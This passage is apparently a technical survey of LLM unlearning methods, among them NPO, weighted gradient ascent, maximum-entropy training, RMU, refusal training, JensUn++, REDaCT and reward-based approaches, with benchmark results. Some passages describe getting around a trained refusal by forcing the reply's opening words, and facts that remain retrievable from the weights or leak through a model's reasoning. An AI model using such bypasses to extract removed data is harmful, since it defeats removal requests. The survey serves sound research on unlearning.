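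Under gradient ascent, log p′ can fall by a constant amount per step. Under NPO, the weight shrinks as log p′ falls, so the decline slows, and its total size eventually grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This is roughly what Zhang and colleagues mean when they prove that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. NPO does not stop the decline, and they think some divergence from the original model is probably unavoidable. With a retain term, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results on TOFU when half of the data had to be forgotten, whereas earlier methods had struggled with 10%.

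The formula also links NPO to fact erasure. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent, which never slows down. At β = 1, the weight cancels the factor of 1/p′, leaving the gradient of fact erasure multiplied by 2/(p′ + p). This multiplier at most doubles during training, so NPO nearly stops, as fact erasure does.

### Which gradients do the damage

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, studied how each objective's gradient affects the forget set and other data. At every training step, they took the dot product of that gradient with the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss. A negative product means the step raises the ordinary loss, which is the aim on the forget set but harmful on other data.

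Wang and colleagues removed 5% of TOFU's fictional authors from Llama 2 7B in about 60 steps. With gradient ascent, the product reached about −350,000 on the forget set and was about as large on the other data. They attribute this to the factor of 1/p, which gives the most weight to tokens that the model has already forgotten. This weighting greatly magnifies even a slight conflict between forgetting such a token and keeping other knowledge. The early layers changed most, and Wang and colleagues think these layers hold much of the model's general knowledge.

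Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), multiplies the term for each token by p^α, where p is that token's current probability. If this weight acts as a plain multiplier on the gradient, α = 1 cancels the 1/p factor and makes WGA the same as fact erasure applied to each token. WGA worked best with α at 5 or 7, which makes the gradient shrink even earlier than it does in fact erasure. The vanishing gradient was therefore useful, though it looks like a defect when the goal is to bring p to zero.

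The next table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much text the models still held after the removal of 10% of the authors. All the methods used the same kind of retain term.

| Objective | Removed authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Training on a replacement answer only | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| WGA | 0.03 | 0.66 |

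Training on a replacement answer did not lower the first score, which fits the earlier finding that false answers do little unless the training also suppresses the true one. Ordinary NPO calculates one weight for a whole answer, so training slows down on every word at once. Wang and colleagues found that this weight tends to favour examples that can be forgotten with little harm elsewhere, but that many of these examples also contribute little to the forgetting. Using a separate weight for each token avoids much of this problem. For instance, training can keep lowering the probability of an author's name after the words around it have become unlikely.

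WGA does not score best on every measure. When Wang and colleagues removed 5% of the authors from Llama 2 7B, NPO had better forget quality, although neither method came close to passing the test. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to lose as much of the removed text as possible, whereas forget quality rewards similarity to a retrained model. A retrained model still gives the true answer some probability, so an objective can reduce forget quality by pushing that probability too low.

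NPO also works poorly when removal requests arrive one after another. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, removed 1% of the TOFU authors at a time, using the latest model as the new reference p for each request. The model became useless after a few requests, but it remained usable when they kept the first model as the reference throughout. This is probably because each new reference already includes the damage from earlier requests, so the weight starts again at 1. But keeping the first model means the company still stores everything that people have asked it to remove.

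### What the model outputs instead

The objectives described so far do not specify a replacement answer, and the resulting outputs fall roughly into three groups: near misses, invented answers and gibberish. Yuan and colleagues give examples of all three for TOFU's fictional authors.

When asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, whose name in the dataset is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the model answered "Fatima Al-Sabah" after NPO, a plausible name for someone from Kuwait. When asked for memorable books by Takashi Nakamura, the NPO model misspelled his name, listed one real title and a slightly garbled version of another, and added two that do not exist. A reader could not tell the real titles from the false ones. After gradient ascent with a retain term, the model answered the same question by repeating "Nak" over and over.

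The mixture of true and false titles is typical of NPO, which lowers the probability of the true answer gradually. When Yuan and colleagues used it to remove 1% of the authors, the average probability of the true answers fell from 0.89 after one epoch to 0.02 after nine. By then forget quality was 0.92, close to the maximum, but 27.5% of the model's answers still implied the true one. A model can give one exact sentence a tiny probability and still express the same fact in other words.

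Made-up answers can do more harm when they concern real people. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained models to unlearn several real topics, including a famous singer's conservatorship, and published sample answers to a question about a well-known incident in the singer's life. The models trained with NPO and with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, replaced the incident with damaging false claims about the singer. The model trained with PDU, a third suppression method, produced the names of other celebrities and then repeated "2007". Peleg and colleagues consider such outputs ethically and legally unacceptable because the developer cannot control them.

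These answers make suppression look worse than error injection in one respect. A company that trains a model to give a specific false answer can check that answer for defamation first. With suppression, the false answer is likely to be one the model already gave a high probability, and for a question about a celebrity scandal, that may well be another scandal. Someone who asks a company to remove an embarrassing fact could end up with a worse falsehood in its place.

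The models can also give wrong answers to questions unrelated to the removed fact. Peleg and colleagues removed knowledge of the *Challenger* disaster, using training data in which the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. They then asked which letter in that word is the first to repeat. The original model correctly answered L. The NPO model answered C, which appears only once, and the PDU model answered E. The GradDiff model produced a rambling list of letter positions. The training had evidently tied the suppression to the word as well as to the disaster. Peleg and colleagues recommend adding harmless questions that contain the same word to the retain set.

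The squeezing effect explains some of this pattern. Near misses would be expected early on, when the runner-up becomes more probable than the true answer. A single such change can also lead to an invention, because a language model continues from the words it has already produced. If the first word of a name is wrong, the model completes the name and continues fluently. Repetition may come later, when nearly all the probability is on a few tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest this explanation for repeated phrases reported in earlier work. This order is only a plausible guess, because none of these experiments followed a single fact through all the stages.

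### Spreading the probability evenly

The maximum-entropy objective does say where the probability should go: equally to every token in the vocabulary. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is highest when all the options are equally likely:

H(P) = −Σⱼ P(j) · log P(j)

Yuan and colleagues propose this objective because they doubt that a retrained model is a good target, since its answers are unpredictable and may well be made up. On TOFU, with GPT-4o as the judge, the model trained without the removed authors gave confident false answers to 74% of the questions about them. Their objective instead trains the model to imitate one with random weights, which predicts each token at random.

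Let P_t be the model's distribution at position t of a text with T tokens, and let U be the uniform distribution over a vocabulary of K tokens. The loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

L_ME = (1/T) · Σₜ KL(P_t ‖ U) = log K − (1/T) · Σₜ H(P_t)

Since log K is constant, minimising this loss maximises the average entropy. The loss and its gradient are both zero when every token has probability 1/K, so this training has a stopping point, unlike gradient ascent.

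In the Spain example, the entropy starts at 0.91, and the maximum for four options is log 4, or 1.39. A first step of size 1 lowers the probability of "Spain" to 0.58 and raises that of "Portugal" to 0.21, much as gradient ascent does. But this loss lowers the logit of any answer whose probability is above exp(−H), which is 0.40 at the start, and raises the logits of the others, so the probability of "Portugal" can't keep rising toward 1. Training ends with all four options at 0.25, whereas gradient ascent raised "Portugal" to 0.945 in eight steps.

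Yuan and colleagues combine the loss with ordinary training on the retain set, which they call gradient descent (GD), and name the method ME+GD:

L = α · L_ME(forget set) + L_GD(retain set)

The main TOFU experiments use an α of 0.1. The entropy loss covers the question as well as the answer, while most unlearning methods use only the answer. Leaving the question out made the model's performance on the retain set less stable.

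Forget efficacy is their combined score, from 0 to 1, for how little of the removed content remains in the model's answers and answer probabilities. When they removed 10% of the TOFU authors, ME+GD scored 0.95, compared with 0.77 for NPO and 0.93 for gradient ascent with the same retain loss. Its score for general usefulness stayed between 0.73 and 0.75 whether they removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and extra training did not reduce it. They then removed knowledge of 20 real people from Llama 3 8B. Forget efficacy rose from 0.30 to 0.93, and usefulness on questions about other people fell from 0.61 to 0.49. By these measures the method improves on plain suppression, but the drop in usefulness on Llama 3 shows that a bounded loss doesn't completely protect related knowledge.

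Forget quality is hard to interpret for the same method. When 10% of the authors were removed, it rose to 0.29 after the second epoch, a passing score, and fell to 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ after the third. The sample answers were unreadable after both epochs. The second score passed only because the model's probabilities, while moving toward a flat distribution, were briefly in the same range as the retrained model's.

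### Random outputs and random activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) also replaces knowledge with something random, but does so inside the network. Training takes the hidden state hᵢ at each position of a forget text, at one chosen layer, and moves it towards a random vector u multiplied by a constant c:

L_RMU = average over i of ‖hᵢ − c · u‖²

The entries of u are random numbers between 0 and 1, and c sets how far the hidden states have to move. The maximum-entropy loss fixes the output distribution but not how the model produces it. RMU fixes the hidden states at one layer but doesn't constrain the logits that later layers compute from them, so the output distribution could be flat or sharply peaked. Patil and colleagues take an approach between the two, maximising the entropy of predictions read from the intermediate layers as well as the final one.

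RMU's loss does not specify what the model should output, so the method is sensitive to its settings. Wang and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the 22nd layer worked better than the 11th or the 33rd, and that a badly chosen value of c could hinder forgetting. In Peleg and colleagues' test with the letters of "Challenger", the RMU model repeatedly produced the word "Answer".

ME+GD outputs are no more readable. For the question about Takashi Nakamura's books, the model repeated a single Cyrillic letter. When Yuan and colleagues asked about the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the model still gave the true answer after one epoch but produced a jumble of word fragments and random characters after two. A model with random weights, which ME+GD is meant to imitate, repeated the Portuguese word "depois". Training only makes the distribution nearly flat, so some tokens remain slightly more likely than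 others. If the software always picks the most likely token, a tiny difference is enough to select the same one again and again.

Training towards maximum entropy makes a model less likely to say "I don't know", because the objective raises the entropy of the next-token distribution. To produce that sentence reliably, the model must give a high probability to "I", then "don't", then "know", and each of those distributions has low entropy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, a completely flat distribution would produce any given four-token sentence about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

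A flat distribution over plausible answers would not help either. If the model gave every country the same probability after the Madrid prompt, the distribution would contain no information about the location, but the model would still name a country at random. The user would see a confident answer with no sign that it was chosen at random.

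## Training the model to say it does not know

Abstention maximises the probability of a set reply d, such as "I don't know", after a prompt x about the removed fact. For a reply of several tokens, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(dₜ | x, d₁, …, dₜ₋₁)

where dₜ is token t of the reply. At each position this is error injection with a word of the refusal as the target.

Whether the model refuses depends mostly on the first token. If "I" replaces "Sweden" in the four-token example, "Spain" is still the second most likely first word after training. Once the model has written "I", it can easily continue with "don't know". But anyone who can make the reply begin with "It is in" bypasses the choice of first token, where the refusal competes with the fact.

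### What the reply claims

The loss depends only on the string d, but readers will interpret different strings differently. "I don't know" is a claim of ignorance. "I can't share that" is a refusal, which leaves open whether the model could answer. An empty reply, or a meaningless one such as "dummy", contains no claim.

Suppose a woman has asked for her private phone number to be removed from a model. The reply "I don't know her number" doesn't show that she asked, since a model that had never seen the number might well say the same, but it is false if the number is still in the weights. "I can't share her number" suggests that there is a number to share. Users learn nothing about her from this reply if the model gives it for every private person, but if the model gives it only for people who asked for removal, anyone can identify them by trying names. A meaningless reply has the same problem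 and also looks like a fault, so the user will probably ask again in other words.

For a dangerous procedure, a refusal works better than a claim of ignorance. A model that answers advanced questions about virology is hard to believe when it says it does not know how to grow a particular virus. If the claim is false, it could also mislead a safety tester trying to find out what the model can do. "I can't help with that" makes no claim about what the model knows, and a laboratory safety officer who reads it will know to look elsewhere. After an empty reply, the officer could not tell whether the model was refusing or malfunctioning. However, a refusal also lets an attacker infer that there may be something to extract.

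The wording of a refusal can be almost accidental. Peleg and colleagues chose refusals by asking each model questions it could not answer, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a certain day in 1863, and copying its usual reply. Llama's refusal became "I am unable to verify this information", while a Mistral model's became "I can't assist with that". The same training therefore produces one refusal that suggests a lack of evidence and another that seems to reflect a policy. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reply "No idea" and found that other targets worked equally well. Their method also allows targets that are strings of characters such as "#".

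### Refusal templates and preference training

The simplest way to train abstention is to fine-tune the model on refusal templates:

1. Write a pool of sentences that express ignorance.
2. Replace the true answer to each question in the forget set with a sentence from the pool.
3. Fine-tune the model on these pairs and on the retain set, using the ordinary next-token loss for both.

Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, write the loss as the sum of the two next-token losses. They call the method preference optimisation, but the loss does not include the true answer, so it does not specifically lower that answer's probability. Singh and colleagues call the method rejection tuning and found that it had little effect. They tried to remove facts about ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and counted a fact as known if the model gave it in response to any of several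 rewordings of the prompt. Rejection tuning reduced the share of known facts from 91.0% to 89.1% on fill-in-the-blank prompts and from 78.6% to 74.8% on questions.

Preference training uses the true answer as the rejected response. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, pair it with a refusal as the preferred response and train with DPO. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is the same as AltPO's, with the refusal replacing the false answer, so it also lowers the probability of the true answer. In Singh and colleagues' test, DPO cut the share of known facts to 48.2% on fill-in-the-blank prompts and 42.0% on questions, much lower than rejection tuning did.

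DPO doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. The loss also falls if the refusal and the true answer both become less likely, as long as the probability of the true answer falls by a larger factor. Ren and Sutherland saw preferred responses become less likely in this way. This may be why the judge in the AltPO experiments rejected many answers from the model trained to prefer "I don't know".

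### Editing a fact into a refusal

Editing methods can also use a refusal as the target answer. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five editing methods this way, with each edit mapping a question to a sentence such as "I don't know".

The editing methods were ROME, MEMIT and three later ones, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE. AlphaEdit restricts MEMIT's changes to directions that should not disturb other stored facts. GRACE keeps its edits in a lookup table, and WISE keeps its edits in a side memory. The comparison methods were gradient ascent, two variants of it that add a retain term, and DPO with refusals.

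The main test removed 40 facts that Llama 2 7B had learned in pretraining. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how much of the true answer's wording appears in the reply. The model scored 0.82 before the removal.

| Method | Removed facts | Removed facts, reworded | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary retain training | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
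| DPO with refusals | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent, ROME and MEMIT scored near zero in every column because they left the model unable to answer anything. Of the models that still worked, the one edited with AlphaEdit had forgotten the most. GRACE had almost no effect on reworded questions.

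ROME and MEMIT failed because 40 separate edits changed the weights too much. Refusals, unlike ordinary edits, can share a target, so Li and colleagues joined several questions into one long prompt with a single refusal. This reduced 80 facts to 16 edits. They scored each method by adding its score on other facts to 1 minus its score on removed facts, so a broken model gets about 1 and a perfect one gets 2. With merged questions, ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64 and far above DPO's 1.12.

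The editing methods did less well on facts the model had learned by fine-tuning on invented contracts. AlphaEdit reduced the score on removed contract facts to 0.05, but the score on the other contracts also fell, from 1.0 to 0.25. With DPO, the scores were 0.18 on the removed facts and 0.86 on the other contracts. Li and colleagues suggest that models may store fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editing is better suited to knowledge from pretraining. Most real removal requests concern pretraining knowledge.

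A model can score low on the removed facts without refusing to answer. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the AlphaEdit model replied "204 years ago". The DPO model began with a friendly remark about the book and then named Jane Austen.

To get better refusals, Li and colleagues had the unedited model write one for each question, instructing it to mention the subject and avoid misleading statements. Twenty people then rated the replies from 1 to 5. The tailored refusals fitted the questions better, by 0.39 points for WISE and 0.23 for AlphaEdit. Trustworthiness rose by 0.13 for AlphaEdit but fell by 0.23 for WISE. The tailored refusals also made both methods more robust to rewording. Although the target refusals for both methods were written under the same instruction, one edited model replied that the author was "not within my knowledge base", while the other replied that it could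 not provide information about the book.

### When a refusal depends on the wording

A model can satisfy refusal training by using any feature that separates the forget set from the retain set, and the easiest to learn may be a name or a familiar phrasing. The model may then link a few trigger words to a stock refusal without changing how it retrieves the fact. In that case, it fails to refuse questions about the fact when they lack the trigger words, and it refuses harmless questions that contain them.

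Xiang and colleagues found a clear case of the first problem. They taught Qwen2.5 7B about TOFU's invented authors in English, then used DPO to train it to refuse questions about 1% of them. Before the refusal training, the model scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about those authors. Refusal training in English lowered this score by 90 points, but the same training on German translations lowered it by only 17, and on Chinese translations by 7.

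The original model scored only 11 on the German questions, but its score rose by 61 points when it could reply in English, so it had understood many of them and recalled the facts. Transfer between languages varies a lot. When a model had learned the facts in Turkish, refusal training in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points.

When Peleg and colleagues applied RMU to a forget set about the *Challenger* disaster, it disrupted the model's answers whenever the word "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, but not when it was written "challenger". RMU trains a model to produce random activations, not refusals, but refusal training could also teach a model to react to the capitalized word if that word appears only in the forget set.

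### A bounded loss

JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, replaces the ordinary loss with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far two distributions P and Q are from their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

For the forget set, P is the model's next-token distribution and Q puts all its probability on the next token of the refusal. For the retain set, Q is the original model's distribution. Each position adds between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69) to the loss. The loss in gradient ascent has no lower limit. The loss in ordinary refusal training has no upper limit, so an unlikely refusal can produce a very large loss early in training.

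If q is the probability of the refusal token, the forget loss at one position simplifies to

JSD = log 2 + ½ · [q · log q − (1 + q) · log(1 + q)]

Its gradient with respect to the logits is the ordinary loss's gradient multiplied by (q/2) · log((1 + q)/q). The table compares the two losses, with "push" meaning how far one step of size 1 raises the refusal token's logit.

| q | Ordinary loss | Push | JensUn loss | Push |
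|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

JensUn pushes the refusal's probability up less strongly than error injection does, and its push is strongest when that probability is in the middle of its range. A refusal that starts out very unlikely therefore gains probability slowly, which is a reason to choose one that the model already tends to give. Because the whole gradient shrinks by the same factor, the logits of "Spain" and the other tokens fall in the same proportions as under error injection, and the forget loss does not single out the true answer.

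The main benefit seems to be stability. The retain loss is zero at the start, when the model is identical to the original, and grows only as the model drifts from it. This let Singh and colleagues train for longer without ruining the model. After 1,000 steps on questions about little-known historical events, a judge comparing general replies gave the JensUn model a win rate of 0.46 against the original, where 0.5 means equal quality. The win rate was 0.32 for NPO and 0.03 for gradient ascent with a retain term. Llama 3.2 3B could answer 76% of the forget questions before training and none after 200 steps of JensUn.

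However, the model often failed to finish its refusal. When Peleg and colleagues used JensUn to remove four topics from the same model one after another, 77.2% of its replies to questions about them were gibberish. When asked one question about the singer's conservatorship, the model kept repeating the name of No Doubt's lead singer. It had apparently learned to start with "No", from "No idea", but then completed the band's name instead.

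### Refusing from the middle of an answer

JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to refuse even after it has begun to give the true answer. Suppose the answer is "It is in Spain", with each word as one token. Half the time, the training example contains only the refusal. Otherwise it starts with the first i words of the true answer, and i is chosen with a probability proportional to 1/i. For a four-word answer, this gives:

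| True words before the refusal | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 ("It") | 0.24 |
| 2 ("It is") | 0.12 |
| 3 ("It is in") | 0.08 |
| 4 ("It is in Spain") | 0.06 |

With two true words, the example reads "It is Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." The model learns to produce the refusal after "It is". The training target at the positions of "It" and "is" is also "Unfortunately", so the model learns to start the refusal at those points too. This addresses the weakness described earlier, where someone forces the reply to begin with "It is in".

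Peleg and colleagues also changed the weights on the tokens, giving the first token half of the total and dividing the rest among the others. They did this because a model that starts with the wrong word may never reach the later positions where it has learned the refusal.

The method then balances the two losses. Early in training the model still matches the original, so the retain gradient is tiny and the forget gradient dominates. Later the forget gradient fades and the retain gradient takes over. JensUn++ measures the size of both gradients at the logits, g_f for forgetting and g_r for retaining, and rescales the forget loss:

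α = ‖g_r‖ / (‖g_f‖ + ε)

L = λ_f · α · L_forget + λ_r · L_retain

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If g_f is ten times as large as g_r, α is about 0.1 and the two gradients are about equal in size before the fixed weights λ_f and λ_r apply. If forgetting has almost stopped, α can exceed 1 and strengthen the forget gradient. The rescaling applies only when both losses are above 0.00001. Without this condition, a retain gradient of zero at the start would set α to zero and forgetting would never begin.

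To keep the model from refusing in response to trigger words alone, Peleg and colleagues pair each forget question with a retained question in the same format. For example, the counterparts of "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" include a question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Other retained questions contain the word "Challenger", such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep. The model then has to use the subject of the question to decide whether to refuse. Pairing improved every method they tried it with. In the four-topic test, JensUn++ produced no gibberish and revealed fewer of the removed facts than any of the four other methods.

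### Refusals in models that reason first

Reasoning models complicate abstention because they can state the fact in their reasoning and then claim not to know it. Yoon and colleagues built R-TOFU to study this. They added reasoning to TOFU's questions and answers, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the result, and compared three kinds of refusal:

- **Direct:** "I don't know" replaces both the reasoning and the answer.
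- **Answer-only:** "I don't know" replaces the answer. The original reasoning stays in the text, but the loss ignores it.
- **Reasoned:** new reasoning considers the question, becomes uncertain and ends in a statement that the model doesn't know.

The table gives the results for removing 1% of the authors. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Refusal | Usefulness on other questions | Forgetting in the answer | Forgetting in the reasoning | Average |
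|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.695 | 0.343 | 0.407 | 0.4818 |
| Answer-only | 0.679 | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0.5597 |
| Reasoned | 0.604 | 0.675 | 0.535 | 0.6045 |

Training on answer-only refusals removed the fact from most answers but left it almost untouched in the reasoning. If users can read the reasoning, this training does little to protect private data. Training on reasoned refusals had the best average but made the model somewhat less useful.

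The averages fell as the forget set grew. With 10% of the authors in the set, reasoned refusals averaged 0.40, below the 0.46 for the best gradient-ascent method, which suppressed only the reasoning. The direct refusals also depended heavily on whether the model reasoned first. By the fourth epoch, training seemed to have removed the facts completely, but the model gave many of them again when Yoon and colleagues made it skip its reasoning.

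Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, argue that R-TOFU's scores can mislead, and measured the same kind of training differently. A judge first decided whether each answer leaked the fact, then sorted the answers that did not into refusals, hallucinations and collapses (incoherent streams of tokens). After training on reasoned refusals, the refusal rates among answers that did not leak were 0.741, 0.125 and 0.424 for 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. Leaks were common, and across all answers the model refused about 20 of 40 questions, 8 of 200 and 28 of 400.

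### Correcting the reasoning as the model writes it

Maccoby and Wang's method, REDaCT, leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes while the model reasons. Its first part is a small classifier that detects whether each sentence leaks a removed fact. They train it on reasoning about the removed authors (labeled by Claude Sonnet 4.6), harmless reasoning about other authors, and refusals. The second part is a corrective embedding, a short sequence of learned vectors that the system inserts into the model's input as if they were tokens.

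The process has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer.
2. The classifier finds the first sentence of the reasoning that leaks a fact.
3. The system deletes that sentence and everything after it, adds the corrective embedding, and has the model continue from there.
4. It repeats this until it finds no more leaks or reaches a limit of three rounds, and then checks the answer in the same way.

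In one example, the question is who wrote *Crimson Horizon*. The model's reasoning begins "Let me think about this" and then names the author. The system cuts the sentence that names the author. In the desired continuation, the model ends its reasoning and replies that it doesn't have enough information.

The loss for the corrective embedding combines the next-token losses of three possible continuations:

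L = L_refusal + max(0, m_f − L_leak) + max(0, L_other − m_r)

The first term makes the refusal likely. The second makes the leaking text less likely, but stops once its loss reaches m_f. The third uses unrelated reasoning from the retain set to keep the model's writing coherent, and stops once the loss on that reasoning is below m_r. The model hallucinated more when m_r was 0, and its reasoning collapsed more often when m_r was 3 or above. Setting m_r to 1 avoided both problems.

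The next table shows the results for removing 10% of the authors. The last three columns divide up only the answers that did not leak.

| Method | Answers without a leak | Refusal | Hallucination | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.190 | 0.013 | 0.947 | 0.039 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary retain training | 0.103 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.049 |
| Gradient ascent with a divergence penalty | 0.230 | 0.033 | 0.924 | 0.043 |
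| Reasoned refusals | 0.165 | 0.424 | 0.394 | 0.182 |
| R²MU | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.993 |
| REDaCT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

REDaCT's refusal rate was also 1.0 for the two smaller forget sets, while R²MU collapsed in at least 95% of cases at every forget-set size. Maccoby and Wang then wrote indirect questions that each drew on several removed facts. REDaCT still leaked nothing in its answers and refused at least 93% of the time. The corrections added only 5.9% to the response time on questions about removed authors, because refusals are short.

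The fact is still in the model, however, and anyone who runs the model without REDaCT can retrieve it, so the method suits only companies that serve the model themselves.

### Separate losses for forgetting and refusing

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FASD, a method for models that take both images and text. FASD uses separate losses to suppress the fact and to teach the refusal, and it has three parts, called channels. The researchers tested it on invented people with photographs and biographies.

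The knowledge channel applies NPO to each token of the true answer and ignores the rest of the sentence. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it lowers only the probability of "Jasper Norwood". This loss uses the true text regardless of the model's current reply, so it stays active after the model starts to refuse.

The behaviour channel trains the model to refuse. The model writes a reply to a question, and a frozen copy of the original model receives the same text with an instruction that the information is unavailable. At each position, training moves the model's next-token distribution towards the copy's. But if the reply already contains "Jasper", the copy may continue with "Norwood" despite the instruction. FASD therefore sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero in the copy's distribution and rescales the rest before training the model on it.

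The retain channel does the same for questions that the model should still answer, except that the frozen copy receives the correct answer.

Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the people from Qwen3-VL-8B and then repeated the training, leaving out a different part each time. The first two columns of scores give accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed people. In the "forced choice" column, the model could not refuse. GPT-4o-mini rated the refusals out of 5.

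| Version | Removed people | Removed people, forced choice | Refusal quality | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FASD | 5.0% | 15.8% | 4.42 | 62.3% |
| No knowledge channel | 42.5% | 50.0% | 4.10 | 49.2% |
| No behaviour channel | 53.3% | 58.3% | 1.09 | 60.2% |
| No masking of forbidden tokens | 16.7% | 21.7% | 4.50 | 57.0% |
| No retain channel | 3.3% | 8.3% | 5.00 | 2.2% |

Without the knowledge channel, the model refused well in open conversation but still picked the right answer half the time when it had to choose from a set of answers. It refused everything when the retain channel was removed. Both results support using separate losses.

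The result for the version without the behaviour channel is harder to explain. It still had the loss meant to remove the knowledge, but its accuracy on the people it was meant to forget was 53.3%, not far below the original model's 61.7%. The knowledge channel did little by itself. Although the two channels have separate losses, most of the forgetting appeared only when both were present.

The forgetting extended further beyond the training questions in some models than in others. On the benchmark's separate test set, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B's fell from 49.2% to 7.5%.

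## Rewarding a more general answer that omits the fact

A refusal can withhold useful information that doesn't depend on the removed fact. Suppose a developer has removed a model's knowledge of Bruce Lee, and a user asks which martial art Lee created and how it influenced entertainment. The model could explain how martial arts films became popular and how actors train for fight scenes, without mentioning Lee or his style, Jeet Kune Do. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) make this kind of general answer a separate objective.

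Some questions have no suitable general answer. A paragraph about how phone numbers work would not help someone who asks for a woman's phone number. After the Madrid prompt, "Europe" would be true and more general than "Spain", but it rules out most of the world's countries. Balbastre and colleagues count anything that helps to reconstruct the removed fact as a leak, so "Europe" would probably fail their test.

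Dangerous subjects often allow a general answer. For example, a student who asks about growing a virus can still learn how laboratories contain one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a similar approach in GPT-5's safety training, which rewards partial help and penalises unsafe content according to its severity. This training aims to make the output safe, though, and the model keeps the knowledge.

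### Scoring groups of answers

Refusal training usually needs a target text, but a good general answer can take countless forms. Researchers therefore let the model write its own answers and score them. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average score, or reward:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], where the model with weights θ writes answer y to question x

The studies below mostly use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, it works as follows:

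1. The model samples a group of answers, for example eight.
2. A reward function gives each answer a score rᵢ.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group to get an advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε), where ε is a tiny constant.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. It stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

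Suppose two of the eight answers are general and score 1, while the other six give the fact and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the general answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all eight give the fact, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the weights. *VeriGate* (2026) tackles this problem in reasoning tasks by scoring individual steps instead.

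GRPO can therefore strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. If 1% of its answers are general, a group of eight has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one. If one answer in 10,000 is general, the chance is 0.08%, or 0.3% for a group of 32. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO increases the probability of success compared with the reference model, but the increase is of little use if the starting probability is practically zero.

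### Rewarding the absence of certain words

The simplest reward checks for forbidden words. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) uses such a reward in a method called PURGE, tested on the famous people in RWKU. GPT-4 reads the model's own answers about a person and lists terms that describe that person, and the researchers keep the best 50. An answer scores 1 if it contains none of these terms and 0 otherwise.

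With Phi-3 Mini, PURGE reduced RWKU's forget score, which measures overlap with the true answers, from 0.52 to 0.42 on ordinary questions and from 0.60 to 0.48 on adversarial ones. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward misses paraphrases. An answer that gives the fact in words missing from the list still scores 1. A refusal, a general answer and a string of gibberish also score 1, so the reward doesn't specify what the model should say instead.

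A reward of 0 or 1 can also give every answer the same score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) tried a graded reward, exp(−m/τ), where m is the number of forbidden terms in the answer. With τ at 0.5, answers with zero, one and two terms score 1, 0.14 and 0.02, so GRPO can favour the least revealing answer even when all of them reveal something. Another version penalises terms more heavily the more closely they relate to the person. This version produced as much forgetting after 500 training steps as the binary reward did after 1,500.

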